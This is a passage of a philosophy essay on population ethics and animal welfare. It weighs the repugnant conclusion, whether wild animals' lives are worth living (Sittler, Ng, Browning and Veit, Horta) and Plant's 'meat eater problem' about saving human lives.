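Some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion because the ways of avoiding it have such serious problems. One argument for accepting it, which a critic of Flocke attributed partly to Tännsjö, starts from the meaning of "barely worth living". A life above the neutral level has more good in it than bad, so it is worth having. If we picture the thousand hens at 2 as wretched, we are probably picturing lives below neutral and then objecting to the total view as if it counted those lives as good.

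This seems right, and it applies strongly to hens, because people find it hard to tell whether a hen's life is above or below neutral. But it shows only that the lives are good, and the original objection was that many slightly good lives should not outweigh fewer excellent ones. Someone can be sure that life is good for every hen at 2 and still prefer the hundred hens at 10.

In *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 philosophers, economists and demographers agreed that a theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it doesn't avoid the repugnant conclusion. Tännsjö, Sebo and John Broome all signed. Spears (2021), another signatory, explained that the signatories had different reasons. Some think the conclusion is true, some are unsure but don't think it would matter much if it were, and others think it makes no sense.

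Some readers complained that the statement was more like a petition than an argument, and that a long list of distinguished names puts pressure on younger researchers. Others thought it was useful to tell researchers that their field had spent decades on a questionable goal. Spears replied that the statement takes a substantive position and that joint papers are normal in a subject that includes economists. The signatures don't prove the statement right, particularly since the signatories have different reasons for agreeing with it, but they do show that a supporter of the total view can't be dismissed just because that view implies the repugnant conclusion.

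Flocke would rather give up the idea that we should promote as much welfare as possible, and she is sympathetic to Frick's account of conditional reasons as a way to do so. She doesn't claim to have shown that this account avoids every problem in population ethics. One commenter on her paper expected many of the people it criticizes to reply that they already knew about the problem, that every theory has similar implications, and that they wouldn't build the farms anyway.

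O'Brien thinks animals make this attitude harder to maintain. It is easier to accept that an imaginary trillion people would be better than ten billion, because nobody will ever have to act on it. But anyone with a spare room can keep mice, and by his figures they produce welfare very cheaply. He finds it implausible that utilitarians ought to spend their money on colonies of happy mice, and he counts this against the total view. A committed utilitarian could reply that the idea seems silly mainly because we are not used to thinking of a mouse's pleasure as worth paying for.

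## What the same reasoning implies for wild animals and for saving human lives

Most of the world's animals live in the wild, where nobody decides how many to breed. In *Wild animal ethics*, Sebo (2021) thinks many of them are much worse off than many domesticated animals, although few academics or campaigners work on their behalf. If preventing bad lives is a reason not to buy eggs from caged hens, it may also be a reason to want fewer wild animals. It could also count against saving a human life, because the person saved may eat chicken for decades and so add to the number of chickens with bad lives.

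### From free-range cows to wild mice

Xavier Cohen's *How Should Vegans Live?*, the essay Sittler was answering, argues that people who are vegan because they care about harm to animals should focus on how much harm their way of life leads to, rather than on whether their food contains animal products. If growing some apples with pesticides harms more animals than producing a piece of meat, they should eat the meat. They should also count the small animals that die in harvests, the effects of their carbon emissions, and any harm by other people that they could prevent. Since a strict diet puts many people off, Cohen recommends a more flexible way of life called "environmentarianism". Someone following it might keep a vegan diet but drive to work, or give up the car but still eat some cheese.

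Sittler makes a similar demand for consistency but applies it to wild animals. His argument is roughly this:

1. Vegetarians who avoid even free-range beef for the animals' sake believe that a free-range cow's life is below the neutral level, so it is better if she never exists.
2. Most wild animals have worse lives than a free-range cow.
3. So most wild animals also have lives below the neutral level.
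4. Wild animals far outnumber livestock.
5. So these vegetarians should want fewer wild animals, and should care about this more than about ending livestock farming.

To support the second premise, he points out that a wild animal may face cold winters, starvation and predators that eat it alive. Most die very young. A lioness might have 20 cubs in her lifetime, a pigeon 150 chicks and a mouse 1,000 young. If the population is stable, only about two of each mother's young survive to replace their parents. For the fourth premise, he uses estimates by Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering.

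| Animals alive at one time | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Livestock, including 17 billion chickens | 24 billion |
| Wild land birds | at least 60 billion |
| Wild land mammals | at least 100 billion |
| Wild fish | at least 10 trillion |

The livestock figure looks low next to Kappes's 40 billion, and neither figure includes farmed fish. But even O'Brien's highest estimate for farmed fish is about a sixtieth of the estimate for wild fish, so the fourth premise still seems to hold.

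Sittler suggests that vegetarians who apply their reasoning consistently might sterilize wild animals or destroy rainforests, and might even eat more meat, because fields contain fewer wild animals than forests. He expects some readers to treat this conclusion as a reason to reject vegetarianism. To those who accept it, he recommends research before any large intervention.

Many vegetarians can reject the first premise. They may think that caged hens have lives below the neutral level, as the estimates of time in pain suggest, but that free-range cows do not. A wild mouse could be worse off than a free-range cow and still have a much better life than a caged hen. Whether these vegetarians should want fewer mice depends on how good or bad the lives of mice are.

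### What evolution predicts about suffering

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1995 that wild animals suffer more than they enjoy. Besides a mathematical argument, he gave a simpler one, that most species have far more offspring than can survive and that an animal that dies before mating has probably had a bad life.

Suppose that *n* animals fail to reproduce for each one that succeeds. Success brings enjoyment *E* and failure brings suffering *S*, and both help to motivate useful behaviour. But feelings use up resources, and each extra unit of resources produces less additional feeling than the one before. If *C*<sub>E</sub> and *C*<sub>S</sub> are the costs of enjoyment and suffering and *M* is a fixed budget, natural selection in effect does the following:

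maximize *E*(*C*<sub>E</sub>) + *S*(*C*<sub>S</sub>), subject to *C*<sub>E</sub> + *nC*<sub>S</sub> = *M*

In this model, *n* animals fail and suffer for every one that succeeds and feels enjoyment, so suffering uses more resources in total than enjoyment of the same intensity. Selection therefore favors less suffering in each failing animal than enjoyment in each successful one. Ng thought this difference would be too small to make up for the number of failures, so total suffering, *nS*, would exceed the successful animal's enjoyment, *E*.

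Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, showed that this doesn't follow, because the result depends on how quickly the returns diminish. Suppose *C* units of resources produce *C*<sup>b</sup> units of either feeling, and 100 animals fail for each one that succeeds.

| Value of *b* | Suffering of each failing animal | Suffering of all 100 |
|---|---|---|
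| 1/3 | *E*/10 | 10*E* |
| 1/2 | *E*/100 | *E* |
| 3/4 | *E*/1,000,000 | *E*/10,000 |

Returns diminish in all three rows, as Ng had assumed, but suffering exceeds enjoyment only in the top one. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, so Groff and Ng conclude that we can't use the model to determine whether suffering or enjoyment is greater. In a talk about the paper, Groff pointed out that the correction does not directly challenge Ng's simpler argument from early deaths.

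Some people have taken the corrected model as evidence that early deaths are not so bad, since it predicts that animals will suffer less from a very common fate. *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* warns against relying on this. An adult mayfly lives for a day or two, so it has little use for pain that teaches it to protect its legs. A baby sea turtle will probably die soon too, but one that survives may need its flippers for 50 years or more. All breeding turtles descend from survivors, and selection does not favor delaying pain until the dangerous early stage is over. The prediction also fails for hunger, which has to keep an animal searching for food no matter how often the animal is hungry.

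These objections seem right, so the evolutionary argument is weak evidence either way. It would be more useful to know what wild animals' lives are actually like.

### The case for happier wild animals

In *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, Browning and Veit (2023) suggest that many wild animals may have lives worth living. They argue that death matters less than people assume, because predators usually kill quickly and even slow kills tend to last only minutes. Shock may also dull the pain. The explorer David Livingstone described feeling "dreamy" when a lion caught him. In experiments, rats exposed to cats became less sensitive to pain, and a drug that blocks the body's natural opioids reversed the effect.

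Fear is harder to judge. Prey animals breed less and feed in different places when predators are around, which some writers take as evidence of constant terror. Browning and Veit reply that the animals may just be cautious, and that chronic stress would harm their health and make them less likely to reproduce. They also list pleasures that pessimists tend to leave out, including eating, curling up in a warm den, playing and exploring, and suggest that merely being alive may feel mildly good.

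If that last suggestion is true, it could matter more than all the others, because it would apply to the many hours in which nothing much happens. It is also among the most speculative, and there are no estimates of wild animals' time in pain comparable to those for chickens. Browning and Veit don't claim to have settled the balance, and they call on researchers to measure it.

Gardner (2022) argues in *Suffering and Meaning in the Lives of Wild Animals* that wild animals' lives can also be meaningful, and that this meaning can offset suffering. A hedonist could count this meaning only if the animals enjoyed it.

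### Two million cod eggs

Even if adult animals usually live well, most wild animals never become adults. Horta (2010), in *Debunking the idyllic view of natural processes*, says that most animals are small and die soon after birth, although people picture tigers and gazelles when they think about nature. A bullfrog lays between 6,000 and 20,000 eggs at a time, and an American lobster about 8,500. Most of the young that hatch starve or get eaten before they have much chance to enjoy anything.

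Horta takes two objections seriously: very young animals may not be sentient, and their lives may be too short to contain much suffering. He thinks their numbers are large enough to outweigh both, and uses Atlantic cod as an example. A cod can produce two million eggs, of which two on average will become adults. Browning and Veit repeat his calculation and add the adults' enjoyment. They assume that 10% of the eggs hatch, that the young are 10% sentient, and that each suffers as intensely as possible for 10 seconds:

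2,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 seconds = 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days of extreme suffering

The two survivors live for 16 years each, or 11,680 days between them. If their lives are only just good, with an average welfare of 0.1 on a scale where the worst suffering is −100, their enjoyment offsets 11,680 × 0.001 = 11.7 days of extreme suffering. The total is therefore positive, with about five times as much enjoyment as suffering. (The paper says more than eight times, but its own numbers give five.)

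Small changes to the assumptions reverse this result. If each young cod suffers for a minute instead of 10 seconds, the suffering comes to 13.9 days and outweighs the enjoyment. If the young are fully sentient when they hatch, it comes to 23 days even with the original 10 seconds. But if cod become sentient only after most of the young have died, there is hardly any suffering. Browning and Veit report that sentience may begin anywhere from before hatching to several months after birth, depending on the species.

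The calculation also shows that most cod could have bad lives even if cod as a whole enjoy more than they suffer. On the total view, the long lives of the two survivors can then make up for the short, miserable lives of the rest. The stricter versions of the procreation asymmetry don't allow this, so someone who holds one of them could accept all of Browning and Veit's numbers and still want fewer cod.

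### How giving up meat affects wild animals

Farming takes land from wild animals. Matheny and Chan counted this against eating meat because they assumed wild animals have good lives. Shulman (2013), in *Vegan advocacy and pessimism about wild animal welfare*, pointed out that if wild animals have bad lives, the same facts count in favour of eating meat. Each year, a square metre of tropical rainforest produces plant matter containing about 2,000 grams of carbon, compared with about 650 for farmland, so clearing forest to grow animal feed leaves less for wild animals to eat.

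Suppose, for illustration, that each year one person's meat-eating adds five years of chicken life and prevents 100 years of wild animal life, and that a year of a factory-farmed chicken's life is worth −10. If she gives up meat, breeding fewer chickens improves the yearly total by 50 and also adds 100 years of wild animal life. The table shows the overall effect on animals and includes a row for chickens with good lives.

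| | Wild year worth +1 | Wild year worth −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken year worth −10 | +50 + 100 = **+150** | +50 − 100 = **−50** |
| Chicken year worth +10 | −50 + 100 = **+50** | −50 − 100 = **−150** |

On these numbers, giving up factory-farmed chicken is better for animals overall if wild lives are good, but worse if they are bad. The effect is zero when a wild year is worth −0.5. The result also depends on how many wild years her diet prevents. If it prevented only 20, giving it up would improve the total by at least 30 in either column of the top row.

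That number is very uncertain. A commenter on Shulman's post argued that extra American farmland is more likely to replace grassland than forest, and that temperate grassland is about as productive as cropland. He put the chance that meat-eating reduces wild populations at only slightly above half, partly because nobody knows how climate change will affect them. The answer also depends on whether small invertebrates, which make up most wild animals, can feel anything. If they can't, the effect on farmed animals may well be larger than the effect on wild ones.

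Shulman was agnostic about whether wild animals have good lives. He criticized campaigners who believed that wild animals' suffering far exceeds that of farmed animals but still promoted veganism as the most cost-effective way to reduce suffering in the short term. Some reply that new vegans may come to care about wild animals and eventually help them. This could be true, but as he says, campaigners who make this argument can't then claim that their method has a proven record of reducing suffering.

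### Must vegetarians want fewer wild animals?

A reader of Sittler's essay replied that we have a special responsibility for animals we keep. If a boy catches a mouse in a cornfield, keeps it as a pet and forgets to feed it, we blame him for neglecting that mouse but not the mice still in the field, even though they may be worse off. Likewise, people who pay for hens to exist may owe more to those hens than to wild birds. This explains why a vegetarian might deal with farms first, but it doesn't show that she has no reason to help wild animals. We would still think well of the boy if he fed a starving mouse in the field.

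Vegetarians can also say that causing suffering is worse than allowing it. Sittler answers with the case of a fawn that has broken her leg and can't escape a forest fire. You have a rifle and could kill her instantly without sacrificing anything. If you care about harm to animals, it seems wrong to walk away and let her burn, so allowing wild animals to suffer can't always be morally neutral.

He is right about the fawn, but her case is unlike destroying a rainforest. She already exists, and everyone knows she has only agony ahead. Clearing a forest would itself burn and starve animals, including many whose lives are worth continuing. Someone who thinks causing harm is worse than allowing it can therefore shoot the fawn and leave the forest alone. Such a person can also object to buying factory-farmed chicken as a way of reducing wild populations, because this would cause hens to suffer in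 order to prevent other suffering. Utilitarians can't rely on the distinction between causing and allowing harm in the same way.

Sittler thinks the strongest objection may be that we don't know whether wild animals' lives are worth living. He answers that we are also uncertain about farmed animals. That is less true now of caged hens, whose pain researchers have estimated in some detail. He argues more convincingly that people may use uncertainty as an excuse to leave things as they are. Wolves, for example, disappeared from Scotland in the 1700s. Anyone who worries more about the unknown effects of bringing them back than about the unknown effects of wolves elsewhere may be favouring what already exists.

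Uncertainty counts heavily against drastic action, though, because a destroyed rainforest would be very hard to restore if its animals turned out to have had good lives. The idea that removing wild animals would be an improvement is called the "logic of the logger", a term for which Browning and Veit cite John and Sebo's *Consequentialism and Nonhuman Animals* (2020). Browning and Veit reply that even if wild animals' lives are bad, making those lives good would be better than preventing them, where possible.

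People can sometimes help wild animals. They have eliminated rabies from foxes in much of Europe by vaccinating them, and Sittler suggests fitting old elephants with dentures so that they don't starve when their teeth wear out. A critic might object that longer-lived elephants would leave less food for other animals. Sittler answers that if animals compete so closely that nobody can help one without harming another, most of them are probably barely surviving, which makes it more likely that their lives are bad.

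Contraception may avoid this problem. According to *Improving wild animal welfare through contraception*, reducing birth rates can increase survival, and there is some evidence that it improves the condition of horses, rabbits and deer. With fewer young competing for food, those that are born may live better. If wild lives are bad, contraception would then help both by preventing some of them and by improving others. If they are good, supporters of the total view would have to weigh the improvement against the good lives that never begin.

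### Saving someone who eats meat

Plant (2022), in *The Meat Eater Problem*, argues that concern for farmed animals may conflict with the widely accepted duty to save human lives. In Singer's famous example, you walk past a child drowning in a shallow pond, and you plainly ought to save her even though it would ruin your clothes. Singer also thinks that buying factory-farmed meat is wrong because of the suffering it causes. But if the child survives, she will probably eat meat for decades and so contribute to that suffering.

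Most people agree that we need not save a life if saving it would be the greater evil. For example, you could let a dictator drown if he would otherwise go on to torture thousands of people. Plant asks whether an ordinary meat-eater's diet could do enough harm that we need not save the meat-eater's life either. He says that someone who objects to factory farming could reasonably think it does, but he doesn't claim this himself.

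He simplifies the problem by considering only chickens. Using Matheny and Chan's figures, he estimates that Americans' diets create about 1.44 billion years of chicken life annually, or about five for each person. Let *h* be the happiness in an average year of human life and *u* the unhappiness in an average year of a factory-farmed chicken's life. Considering only these effects, saving a meat-eater makes things worse if:

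5*u* > *h*

If an average person is as happy as an average chicken is unhappy, the chickens' unhappiness is five times the person's happiness. Plant finds this comparison plausible because most of his waking hours feel only mildly good, while many chickens spend the last part of their lives in chronic pain.

One could reply that human lives also contain friendship and knowledge, or that a chicken's suffering matters less because chickens have a lower moral status. For either reply to work, if humans are as happy as chickens are unhappy, these other goods would have to be worth four times as much as the happiness in a human life, or the discount on chickens' suffering would have to be at least 80%. Plant doubts that either adjustment could be so large. A 30-year-old with 40 years left would take 40/5 = 8 years to cause as much unhappiness as all the happiness ahead of her, and he doubts that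 meat grown from cells will arrive in time.

But several moderate adjustments could be enough together. If the other goods in human life double its value and chickens' suffering counts half as much as ours, the ratio falls from 5 to 1.25. If we also expect a quarter less suffering because there is a good chance that farming will improve, the ratio falls to 0.94, and saving the person makes things slightly better. Plant accepts that some people will reach this result, but warns against choosing the adjustments to get the answer we want.

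Another reply is that the rescuer doesn't harm any chickens, because the person she saves will decide what to eat. Some philosophers give less weight to effects that depend on someone else's choices. Plant thinks this discount would be too small to matter much, but people who care strongly about the difference between causing and allowing harm may disagree. The prior-existence view also avoids the problem, but only because it ignores the suffering of chickens whose existence depends on the decision, even when the decision is whether to buy a chicken.

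The rescuer could also save the person and try to prevent the harm. If a lecture about chickens had a 10% chance of making him give up meat for good, it would reduce the expected harm by 10%. Instead of lecturing him, she could save him and donate to an animal charity. But if letting him drown is better than saving him, and donating is better than not donating, a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, would judge it best to donate and let him drown.

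Plant argues that even if all this were true, no one should start killing meat-eaters, because causing a death is usually much worse than allowing one, and campaigning against factory farms would do far more good than going to prison for murder. The argument is weaker in poor countries, where people eat much less meat, although he thinks meat-eating still somewhat reduces the value of giving to charities that save lives there.

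Many people will be more confident that they should save the child than they are of any estimate of how unhappy chickens are. They can reasonably take the conclusion that they shouldn't as evidence that the estimate, or the way of adding up welfare, is wrong. They can also keep their objection to factory farming, because avoiding chicken harms them far less than drowning would harm the child. But utilitarians who accept the estimate can't reject this conclusion as easily. Their best answer may be to improve farms, since the conflict disappears if chickens' lives rise above the neutral level.

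Plant also leaves out wild animals, and including them could reverse his result. Suppose a rescued person's diet adds 50 units of chicken misery a year and prevents 100 years of wild-animal life, as in the earlier example. If each year of wild-animal life is worth −1 unit, her diet improves the total for animals by 50 units a year, which is a further reason to save her. People who think that both factory-farmed chickens and wild animals have terrible lives therefore can't conclude from the chickens alone that saving a human life does more harm than good.
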